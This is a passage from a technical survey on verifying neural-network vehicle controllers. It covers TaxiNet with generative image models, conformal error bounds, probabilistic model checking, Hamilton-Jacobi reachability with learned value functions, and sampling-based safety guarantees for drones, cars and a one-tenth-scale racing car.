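Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small version of TaxiNet. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) A flight simulator supplied images from a camera on the wing of a Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second. Each image becomes a greyscale picture of 8 × 16 pixels. Let p be the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and θ its heading error. The steering angle in degrees is

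φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where the hats mark the network's estimates. Every 0.05 seconds, the state changes to

p⁺ = p + 0.25 sin θ
θ⁺ = θ + 0.05 tan φ (in radians).

With perfect estimates, the formula steers the aircraft back to the line. If the position estimate is always wrong by 1 metre, the aircraft settles 1 metre off the line, because the formula's steering command is zero there. A constant heading error of 1 degree shifts the path by 0.6 metres. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre.

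Nobody can work out the loop's behaviour from equations alone, because no equation links the state to the image. Even in constant light, the view at a given p and θ varies with the skid marks and with whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Searching all possible images is also infeasible, because halving the brightness range of each of the 128 pixels already divides the set of images into 2¹²⁸ pieces, about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly all of these pieces contain only noise, and no formula identifies the ones with images that look like a runway.

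### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes the state and two latent inputs, which have no fixed meaning and account for differences between images taken in the same state. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Because most verification tools required plain ReLU networks, they also trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator.

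Connecting this generator to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs: two state variables and two latents. The pixels become one of its inner layers, and the methods for aircraft collision avoidance apply again. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. Because steering is continuous, the verification tool computed the smallest and largest steering angles in each cell over all latent values, rather than listing the possible advisories.

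The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for aircraft starting near an edge and pointing outwards. For all starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the result also holds for all later times.

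This guarantee covers every image that the generator can make with both latents between −0.8 and 0.8. The training range was −1 to 1, but the researchers left out its outer parts because images from them often had visible flaws. The range that the proof covers therefore depends partly on a judgement about which images look right.

A real image almost never matches a generated one exactly, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover even the training images. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, where a distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black. In the worst case for the generator they chose, the runway's edge line had a slightly different angle. They also used this test to identify a poor candidate that seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof with that generator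 would not have covered how TaxiNet responds to a dash.

### Larger images and a car that brakes

The cell method also adds excess at every step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced this excess by keeping the dependency between state and steering angle within each control period, and by joining two periods into one calculation before rounding the result up to whole cells. The final reachable set for the taxiing aircraft fell from 661 cells to 240.

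The second system is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A network estimates the distance to the vehicle from a camera image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times per second. The analysis divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 100 × 100 cells.

Analysing one control period at a time proved nothing, even for a car that is far away and almost stationary. Each cell is 0.6 metres long. A car at 0.3 metres per second moves only 0.015 metres in one period, but it may cross into the next cell, and the analysis treats that entire cell as reachable. In the computed set, the car can therefore advance 0.6 metres per period and cover the full 60 metres in five seconds, while the real car would cover at most 1.5 metres. Cai and colleagues proved more by analysing two or three periods together. Slowing the controller to 10 decisions per second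 also helped, cutting the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the car was slightly less safe in simulation.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the remaining cells at the original rate.

| Analysis of the braking car | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one period at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
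| Cai and colleagues, two periods joined | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three periods joined | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

A cell is "unsafe" if at least one simulated run from it ended in a collision. More than half of the new safety proofs came from working backwards from the collision until the analysis met one running forwards. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, almost all of it on cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

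The generator in this benchmark is a poor substitute for a camera. On a common measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, its images scored 0.449 against those from the driving simulator. The result therefore covers the generator completely but provides little evidence about how the car would behave with a real camera.

Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different kind of image model. The aircraft's state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latents are physical quantities such as the lighting, so a range of latent values describes a range of conditions an engineer can name. For colour images, this model scored 0.823 with 29,000 parameters, compared with 0.489 for an earlier generator with 3.86 million. With the new model, the analysis decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours. Nearly all the undecided cells were ones it had not yet reached.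 The researchers had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a simpler type to get this far. All the images came from a simulator, and no theorem connects the image model to a real camera.

### A limit measured from data

The analysis can also leave out the image. The controller uses only the estimates, so a bound on their error is enough to compute reachable sets. Conformal prediction obtains such a bound from recorded errors without assuming a particular error distribution.

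Suppose engineers have N recorded errors and accept a probability α that the next error exceeds the limit. They sort the errors by size and take the k-th smallest, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 errors and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the limit is the 95th smallest error. The reason is a counting argument. If the new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the limit only if it lands in one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 values is equally likely. (The same argument can check learned value functions by sampling.)

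If the 95th smallest error in TaxiNet's position estimate were 0.8 metres, the analysis would let p̂ take any value from p − 0.8 to p + 0.8. The steering angle could then differ from the intended one by up to 0.59 degrees. A lower failure probability requires more data. For α = 0.01, the minimum is 99 errors, and the limit is the largest of them. For a failure probability of one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 errors.

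A taxiing aircraft processes many images in sequence, and consecutive errors are similar, so they are not exchangeable. One solution is to treat each whole run as a single data point and record its largest error. Then 99 runs give an error limit that holds throughout a new run with 95% probability.

A single limit for the whole run has to be large enough for the places where perception is worst. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, let the limit depend on the state:

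1. An optimiser divides the states into regions, using runs set aside for this purpose.
2. For each of the remaining runs, the method records the largest error within each region.
3. It applies the formula to each region separately, with failure probabilities that add up to 5%.
4. The reachability analysis allows any error up to the limit of the region that the system is in.

If no error exceeds its limit during a run, the computed sets contain the whole run. The probability that all errors in a new run stay within their limits is at least 95%, so the sets contain the new run with at least that probability.

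Geng and colleagues compared their method with time-dependent limits on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from an image. The second is a one-tenth-scale model racing car that takes a corner using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

| System and limits | Total size of reachable sets | Computing time (hours) |
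|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.508 | 48 |
| Mountain Car, by state | 4.360 | 256 |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 196 |
| Racing car, by state | 2.456 m² | 213 |

The sets for Mountain Car became 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. When a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, the tool has to track each part separately, and these branches multiply. For the racing car, the total area barely changed, but the guaranteed distance from the wall, which matters more for safety, grew from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

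Most of the racing car's branches come from its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Merging similar branches to keep at most 100 per step, instead of 300, halved the analysis time without changing the guaranteed distance. With at most 25, the guaranteed distance fell to 9 centimetres.

### Worst case and probability

Unlike the worst-case proofs in the earlier sections, a probabilistic guarantee covers only a stated share of runs drawn from a particular distribution. In Mountain Car, the starting position is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. A 95% guarantee can hold even if the car leaves the computed sets every time it starts in one particular twentieth of this range. A worst-case proof would rule this out. For the taxiing aircraft, the guarantee also does not cover images of a misleading line that someone has painted on the runway, because they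 do not come from the recorded distribution.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of recordings, so an unlucky set gives a limit that is slightly too low. In tests with 2,000 further Mountain Car runs, the state-dependent limits held in 94.7% to 96.1% of runs, depending on the number of regions and how the method divided the 5% among them.

The reason to accept a probabilistic guarantee is that a worst-case limit on perception error may be useless. If a network misjudges the position by 10 metres in one image out of 10,000, the worst-case limit is at least 10 metres, the distance from the centre line to the edge of the runway. An analysis using that limit could not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, even though one bad image among many good ones would hardly move the aircraft.

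### Mistakes as probabilities

The analysis can also include large errors and how often they occur. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for Boeing's full 24-layer TaxiNet. It divides the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. An aircraft more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off the line is in an error state that it cannot leave.

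The probability of each estimate in a given state is the proportion of recorded images for that state on which the network gave that estimate. For an aircraft in the central band and pointing roughly straight ahead, the network gave the correct estimate on 499 of the dark images and estimated that the aircraft was pointing to one side on 621. The controller and the motion are deterministic, so the whole loop becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of reaching the error state. The size of the network does not matter because only the counts enter the model. The preparatory calculations took 80 seconds on a laptop.

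Watson and colleagues built separate models for bright and dark images, and a pooled model that mixes them. The aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting in the central band, pointing roughly straight ahead.

| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
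| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

These probabilities are correct for the Markov chain, which makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that the recorded proportions equal the true probabilities, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the current state and the light, not on earlier mistakes. Suppose a shadow causes the network to make a mistake half the time. If mistakes are independent from one image to the next, the probability of five in a row is 1 in 32, but if the same shadow stays in view, it may be close to 1 in 2. Watson and colleagues advise treating the error probabilities cautiously.

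Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each proportion with a confidence interval. For example, if a network makes no mistakes in 100 images, the 95% interval for its error probability still runs from 0 to 3.6%. The model checker then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. The result is a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, which holds with a chosen confidence in the data.

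That value can be very conservative. In a simulated task in which an agent moves to a target whose position it can only estimate, the guaranteed success rate was 58%, but the agent succeeded in all 1,000 test runs.

### A contract for the camera

A perception contract reverses the order of the analysis. Engineers first work out how accurate the estimates must be for the controller to keep the system safe, and then check whether the network is that accurate.

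TaxiNet's steering formula shows how such a requirement arises. Suppose the aircraft points straight ahead, the heading estimate is correct and the position estimate is wrong by e. The steering angle is then −0.74(p + e). If the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the line, it still steers left as long as the network's estimate is less than 3 metres too far to the left. A contract could therefore require the error to be smaller than the distance from the line wherever that distance exceeds, say, 1 metre. A full contract would also have to limit the heading error and ensure that the aircraft stays safe at every later step.

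The safety proof then holds for every image on which the network meets the contract, whether or not anyone has recorded a similar one. Showing that the network always meets it in real use is as hard as before, because nobody can define the set of all real images. As Watson and colleagues point out, a contract also gives no measure of safety when the network violates it. Even if the network meets the contract on 99.9% of images, turning that figure into a measure of safety requires a probabilistic analysis.

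### When the light changes

All these methods rely on images from particular conditions, but an aircraft also has to taxi at dusk and in rain. The generator learned from one stretch of runway, conformal prediction requires the new run to resemble the recorded ones, and the Markov chain uses recorded frequencies. Such a change in conditions, called distribution shift, can have a large effect. For TaxiNet, an analysis based on bright images gives an error probability of 3%, but in the dark the same aircraft has one of up to 55%. The pooled figure of 31% is wrong for both conditions. A contract is less affected because its safety proof does not depend on images, but engineers would still have to recheck the network.

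Watson and colleagues therefore analyse each condition separately and then bound the risk over every possible sequence of conditions. From suitable starting states, the risk is at most 30.6% in any 20-step block, bright or dark. After k blocks in any order, it is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ, which is 52% for two blocks and 97% for ten, so the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful. It also covers only conditions that someone has listed and recorded, and it treats light as either bright or dark.

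Recalibration means collecting new errors in the new conditions. The Mountain Car experiment shows that this can work. The network had learned from sharp images and was tested on blurred ones, but the limits still held because the calibration runs contained the same blur. However, each new recording needs the true position as well as the image, and new limits require a new reachability analysis. The method took 256 hours of computing for Mountain Car, so it could not update the limits in the time a passing cloud takes to change the light.

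Engineers can test whether an old analysis still applies in a new environment before relying on it. Peper and colleagues collect data there and compute, for each state, the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old intervals. In the task with the uncertain target, the typical probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing had changed, and zero in all ten environments where a shift had cut the success rate to about half or less. The experiment left out smaller shifts because it was unclear from the data whether those environments still fitted the old model.

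The theorem applies to the lowest score across all states, but the experiments used the median because states with little data made the lowest score too low. The median can be high even if perception has failed in a minority of states, and for an aircraft these might be the states near the edge of the runway.

A monitor can check for unfamiliar images during operation and switch to a fallback controller when it detects them. This helps only if it detects them in time, and the safety argument then also depends on the monitor's reliability.

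Conformal limits can also include a reserve for moderate shifts. If the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, a limit that held with 98% probability under the old conditions still holds with at least 95%. With 99 recorded errors, that limit is the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. Somebody has to choose the reserve in advance, and it cannot exceed the 5% chance of failure that the guarantee allows. TaxiNet's accuracy in classifying the heading fell by 37 points, from 91% on the bright images to 54% on the dark ones. No amount of daylight data can make up for a shift of that size, so the system would need recordings made in the dark.

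## Vehicles avoiding each other: the worst case as an opponent

When a vehicle meets another, the largest unknown is usually what the other will do. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability covers the worst case by treating the other vehicle as an opponent that tries to cause a collision. It computes the states from which the opponent can force a collision within a given time, and a control that avoids one from every other state.

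### The closest approach as a value

In Air3D, a standard test case, an evader and a pursuer move in a plane at the same constant speed v. Each can choose only its turn rate, ω_e for the evader and ω_p for the pursuer. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) describes the encounter by the pursuer's position (x₁, x₂) and heading x₃ relative to the evader.

dx₁/dt = −v + v cos x₃ + ω_e x₂
dx₂/dt = v sin x₃ − ω_e x₁
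dx₃/dt = ω_p − ω_e

The speed is 0.75 metres per second, both turn rates lie between −3 and 3 radians per second, and the vehicles collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other.

Let g(x) be the current distance minus the collision distance, so that g is zero or negative in a collision. The value function V(τ, x) is the smallest g that occurs in the next τ seconds if the evader tries to maximize this number and the pursuer tries to minimize it.

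The result depends on what each player knows. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the opponent may take the evader's choice at each instant into account before making its own. This advantage makes the guarantee cover the worst case, including a gust of wind that does not react to the controls but happens to be the worst one for the control chosen.

A simpler chase has a solution that one can find by hand. Suppose two drones can fly in any direction, the evader at up to 3 metres per second and the pursuer at up to 5, and they collide at a distance of 10 metres. The evader's best choice is to fly straight away and the pursuer's is to fly straight after it, so the distance r shrinks by 2 metres per second and

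V = r − 10 − 2τ.

For a horizon of 20 seconds, V = r − 50. If the drones start 60 metres apart, V is 10, and the evader can always stay at least 20 metres away. If they start 45 metres apart, V is −5, and the pursuer can force a collision.

### The equation, the unsafe states and the safe control

For most systems, nobody can guess the best moves in this way, but V solves a differential equation. Let p be the gradient of V, the list of its slopes with respect to each state variable. The Hamiltonian

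H(x, p) = max over u of min over d of p · f(x, u, d)

is the rate at which V changes along the motion when the control u and the disturbance d are both at their best. The value function then satisfies

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, p), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

This is a variational inequality, which means that neither term may be positive and at least one must be zero. The term V − g cannot be positive because the closest approach is never farther than the current distance. It is zero where the vehicles are already as close as they will get. Elsewhere the other term is zero, and V depends on where the best moves lead. In the drone chase, the slope of V with respect to r is 1, H is 3 − 5 = −2 and ∂V/∂τ is also −2, so the equation holds. If the pursuer were the slower drone, it could never reduce the distance, and V would equal g.

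The sign of V separates the states. Where V is zero or negative, the opponent can force a collision within τ seconds. Researchers call this set the backward reachable tube. Everywhere else the evader has a way out, and the gradient of V gives it. In Air3D, the evader's turn rate enters p · f only through the term

ω_e (p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃),

so the safe control is a turn at the full rate, in one direction if the bracket is positive and in the other if it is negative.

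The vehicle needs this control only at the edge of the tube. As long as V is positive, any command is acceptable, whether it comes from a person or a neural network. A safety filter therefore passes the controller's commands through unchanged and overrides them when V reaches zero. A filter with the correct V works for every controller, so retraining the network does not require a new proof.

### The price of a grid

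A computer usually stores V on a grid of states and works through increasing values of τ, updating each point from its neighbours. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, a grid for three variables has a million points and takes up 4 megabytes, while a grid for six has a trillion points and takes up 4 terabytes. Air3D has only three variables because it uses relative coordinates. Describing the same two vehicles by their own positions and headings takes six variables, and adding a third vehicle brings the total to nine. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

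Faster hardware has changed how quickly engineers can solve the small problems. They used to compute the tube once, over minutes or hours, and store it for use in the vehicle. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute it during operation, so it can follow changes in the wind or the obstacles. They measured these times on one workstation graphics processor:

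| Chase between two vehicles | Points per variable | Grid cells | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms |
| Three states | 101 | 1.0 million | 102 ms |
| Four states | 31 | 0.9 million | 16 ms |
| Four states | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

The coarser grids are fast enough for a control loop that runs 60 to 100 times a second. But Weekly and Bayen state that the problem still grows exponentially with the number of states, and they treat four states as the limit. Even with only 31 points per variable, a nine-state problem would have 26 trillion cells and take up about 100 terabytes.

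A grid solution approaches the true V as the grid gets finer, but on any particular grid it may leave out some unsafe states. On the four-state chase, the new solver's tube was about 7% smaller than an established tool's. Most of the gap came from how the two programs extend V beyond the edge of the grid, and the rest from how strongly they smooth it. With both settings matched, the tubes differed by at most 0.6%.

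### Splitting the system instead of the set

Some larger systems separate into parts that fit on a grid. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, illustrate this with a car that has position (p_x, p_y), heading θ and constant speed v:

dp_x/dt = v cos θ, dp_y/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

The motion in each direction depends only on the heading. The analysis can therefore use two grids of 10,000 points each, one for p_x and θ and one for p_y and θ, instead of one grid of a million points.

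The shape of the dangerous region determines whether the combined answer is exact. A car is inside a rectangular obstacle if p_x is in one range and p_y is in another. Every steering choice therefore leads into the obstacle at a given time exactly when every choice leads into both ranges at that time, so the intersection of the two small results is exact.

Now suppose the car drives diagonally towards the corner of a room and crashes if it hits either wall. It can avoid one wall by turning left and the other by turning right, so each small analysis shows an escape, although the car may be unable to avoid both. *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (2024) attributes such errors to the parts of the system sharing a control, because they may require conflicting values of it.

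A car can pass through the obstacle's p_x range in the first second and its p_y range in the third without touching it, so the small results must be matched instant by instant. Chen and colleagues prove conditions under which this gives the correct tube for a whole time interval. With an opponent, the method still errs on the safe side but is no longer exact, because each small problem is solved for its own worst disturbance, even if no single disturbance is worst for both. Chen and colleagues applied the method to quadrotor models with six and ten states.

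Engineers often compute a tube for each pair of vehicles and combine the tubes, but with three or more vehicles, avoiding one may mean running into another. Bansal and colleagues describe two methods for handling this. One gives the vehicles a strict order of priority, and each plans around the reserved paths of those above it. The other adds a central logic that decides which vehicle avoids which, and its developers proved safety for three vehicles. Both methods require the vehicles to cooperate.

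### A network that learns the value function

Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network that takes x and τ as input and outputs V. Nobody needs to supply correct values for training, because the equation itself shows how wrong the network is. At randomly chosen states and times, the program computes the network's slopes and inserts them into the equation. The training loss is

|V(0, x) − g(x)| + λ · |max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g }|,

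where the first part applies only at τ = 0 and λ balances the two. The first part is necessary because a constant function can also satisfy the equation. Training starts at τ = 0, where the answer is known, and gradually moves to longer times.

The network has three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, with sine activations. ReLU networks did much worse, because their slopes are constant within each linear piece and the loss depends on slopes. On Air3D, the tube's volume error was 0.43%.

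| Problem | States | Grid points at 100 per variable | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative coordinates | 3 | 10⁶ | 16 hours |
| Two vehicles, separate coordinates | 6 | 10¹² | 17 hours |
| Two evaders and a pursuer | 9 | 10¹⁸ | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 10²⁰ | 25 hours |

Training time hardly grows with the number of states. The six-state problem is an easy test, however, because it is the three-state game in other coordinates and its value function is no more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simple underlying structure. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) still describes DeepReach as data-inefficient and reports difficulties with complex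 high-dimensional motion.

In the nine-state game, the pursuer wins if any two of the three vehicles collide, so it can also try to drive the evaders into each other. DeepReach found a region of starting positions from which this works, even though they are safe according to every pairwise tube. When the pursuer started just outside this region, the evaders narrowly escaped.

In the ten-state problem, a car has to go around a stranded vehicle while another approaches in the opposite lane. Here the two moving cars cooperate. The learned control makes the oncoming car swerve towards the kerb while the other passes close to the stranded vehicle. The same network handled a case in which only the oncoming car used the safe control, and that car then swerved harder.

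### How a small error makes an unsafe state look safe

A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under some technical assumptions, the learned function approaches the true one everywhere if the loss goes to zero. In practice the loss never reaches zero, and the program evaluates it at only a finite number of points.

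In the drone chase, suppose a network learns V = r − 10 − 1.9τ instead of r − 10 − 2τ. The term ∂V/∂τ − H, which should be zero, is then −1.9 + 2 = 0.1. Over 20 seconds this error adds up to 2 metres, so the network classifies every distance above 48 metres as safe, although the pursuer can catch the evader from up to 50 metres away. An error of −0.1 would move the limit to 52 metres, which is overcautious but safe. DeepReach's loss penalises both errors equally.

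Several successors changed the training. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists versions that build the condition at τ = 0 into the network and versions that also learn from simulated runs of a planning controller, including one for games with an opponent. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, penalise dangerous errors more heavily. Their network outputs

V = g − τ · (a quantity that is always positive),

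so V can never exceed g. The main part of the loss pushes ∂V/∂τ − H below −ε, where ε is a small safety margin. A network could satisfy this by calling every state unsafe, and in one experiment it did, so another part of the loss keeps V as high as the margin allows. If the network met the target exactly, the tube would contain the true one, and V would be at most ετ too low.

For the two-vehicle game with six state variables, DeepReach classified 1.23% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR. But ConDR classified 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues also used the networks as safety filters for vehicles that otherwise fly straight ahead or, for the quadrotor, hold their initial velocity and orientation. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

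| System | Opponent | Starting states | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 3 states | learned | verified safe | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two vehicles, 6 states | learned | verified safe | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cars, 9 states | none | unverified | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 states | none | unverified | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The six-state result is the most worrying. The starting states were safe according to the grid solution, so a correct filter would have prevented all of these collisions. ConDR had classified almost all states correctly, yet 7.8% of the runs failed. A filter depends on both the sign and the gradient of V, and it takes over at the edge of the tube, where a small error matters most. In the last two rows, some collisions may have been unavoidable.

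The quadrotor has 13 states, more than any system in the original study, but it only has to avoid a fixed cylinder. The largest game with an opponent that Givens and colleagues tested has six states, three fewer than the 2020 chase.

### Buying back a guarantee with samples

If the dangerous error in ∂V/∂τ − H were known to be at most δ everywhere, a correction would be easy: V could be at most δτ too high, so one would treat every state with V below δτ as unsafe. Finding such a δ for all states is about as hard as the original problem. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, therefore test the learned controller on random samples, using a technique called scenario optimization:

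1. Draw N random states from those that the network calls safe.
2. Simulate the learned safe control from each of them.
3. If some runs fail, find the highest V among their starting states, call every state up to that value unsafe, and repeat with new samples. If no run fails, stop.

The number of samples has to satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

Here ε is the share of the remaining "safe" set that may be unsafe, and β is the probability that the samples were misleading and the statement is false. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives 2,000 × 37.84, or 75,683 runs. Lowering β adds few runs because β enters through a logarithm, whereas reducing ε to one in a million takes 1,000 times as many. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula.

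The reasoning is similar to that for a batch of light bulbs. If more than a share ε of the set were unsafe, the probability that N random states would all pass would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which quickly becomes tiny as N grows.

For three cars with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. A check with a million new samples found a failure rate of 5 in a million, well below the method's bound of 1 in 1,000. But large errors in one region can shrink the safe set everywhere, because the method raises the threshold on V for all states at once. For a deliberately undertrained network whose errors were concentrated around one heading, using separate thresholds for ten groups of states enlarged the recovered safe set by 35%.

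The procedure also has to continue until no run fails, so a few rare failures can cost a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k failures among the N runs and choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. With 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, for example, at least 99.979% of the set is safe with 90% confidence. For the three cars, lowering the required safety from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the assured safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. They also prove that conformal prediction, the method used for TaxiNet's errors, leads to the same bound.

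These percentages measure the volume of a set, so they are a poor guide to how often a vehicle will crash. The remaining unsafe states probably lie near the edge of the tube, and a vehicle under a safety filter reaches that edge whenever it gets into difficulty. It may therefore enter the unsafe 0.1% of states far more often than one time in a thousand.

Lin and Bansal's examples also have no opponent, since all the cars try to avoid each other. Both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating an opponent requires knowing its best moves, and in nine dimensions these would also have to come from a learned value function. If that function is wrong, the simulated opponent plays badly and the test is too easy.

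### A coarse certificate with local checks in flight

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, combine a certificate that covers the whole state space and takes little computation with closer checks where the vehicle is. Their example is a simulated race between two drones, with twelve states for their positions and velocities. One drone has to overtake the other before a narrow gate and stay out of the downward airflow beneath the other drone. A controller trained by reinforcement learning does most of the flying.

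For the global certificate, the program simulates runs from pairs of neighbouring starting states under the same commands and records how far the two runs drift apart. It then certifies a state only if its simulated run reaches the target and obeys the safety limits with enough margin to cover the largest drift. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the sampling formula requires about 158 pairs, which take less than a second. Because the certificate uses the largest drift for every state, it rejects many safe states.

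During the race, the drone chooses its controller every 0.1 seconds:

- If its state is in the globally certified region, it uses the learned controller.
- If not, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on that region's edge and simulates 158 runs from inside it. When a run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude its starting state and tries again. If the drone's state lies inside the final ball, the drone still uses the learned controller.
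- Otherwise, a planning controller, which simulates many possible command sequences, steers towards the nearest certified region. No guarantee applies in the meantime.

The planning controller also takes over once the drone has overtaken, to keep it in front. In tests from 500 starting states, the combination succeeded more often than any of its parts alone or than controllers with other safety filters.

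The local check took 47 milliseconds on average and the planning controller 158. A complete decision averaged 126 milliseconds, longer than the 100 available, so the program was not yet fast enough for a real race. The guarantee is also modest, since it allows up to 10% of the sampled states to be wrongly certified, with 99.9% confidence. Smith and colleagues point out that this figure applies to the sampling distribution, not to the states a drone meets in flight. Both certificates also assume that the opposing drone follows one fixed control law that takes it quickly towards the gate, so neither would apply if it tried to block the overtaking drone.

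### Is the worst case too cautious?

Smith and colleagues justify sampling partly on the grounds that worst-case methods can be too conservative in practice. On a road, for example, a car that can swerve with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared crosses a 2-metre gap in 0.9 seconds. In that time, two oncoming cars, each travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, close 25 metres. Every ordinary meeting on a two-lane road therefore includes a moment when the other driver could cause a crash, and a car that had to avoid such states could not use the road. Longer horizons make worst-case methods even more conservative. In the drone chase, each additional second adds 2 metres to the distance that the evader must keep.

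But in the two-vehicle game, caution interfered little with the controller. The true tube filled only 8.6% of the three-state space, and ConDR's filter overrode the controller in 6 to 7% of the time steps against the learned opponent. With a horizon of one second, the filter intervened only when danger was close.

The same experiments show that testing against a weak opponent can make a filter look safer than it is. In the six-state game, vehicles with DeepReach's filter collided in 3.4% of runs against a pursuer that simply turned towards them, and in 9.8% against one that used a learned worst-case strategy, which may still not be the worst possible.

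Assuming the worst case is most useful when nobody can predict the other vehicle or when a collision is unacceptable, however unlikely. In ordinary traffic, the practical compromise is to still treat the other vehicle as an opponent but restrict its moves, for example to turns and speeds that a normal driver would use. The guarantee then fails if the other vehicle exceeds those limits, and a margin can cover only small excesses. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, the collision rate stayed level until the speeds changed by about as much as the margin ε (roughly 5% for ε = 0.05), and then rose.

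## A racing car and a road car that check themselves while driving

Engineers can verify a vehicle's controller before it drives or check its commands while it drives. Researchers have tried both approaches on the F1/10, the kind of one-tenth-scale racing car that Geng and colleagues also analysed, so the two can be compared. One group verified the car's neural network in advance, and another left the network unverified and computed reachable sets during the drive.

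### Verifying the network before the race

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer the car around a square course of corridors. Ten times a second, each network receives a set of lidar distances and outputs a steering angle. The constant throttle limits the car to about 2.4 metres per second. Four numbers describe the car's state: two for position, one for speed and one for heading.

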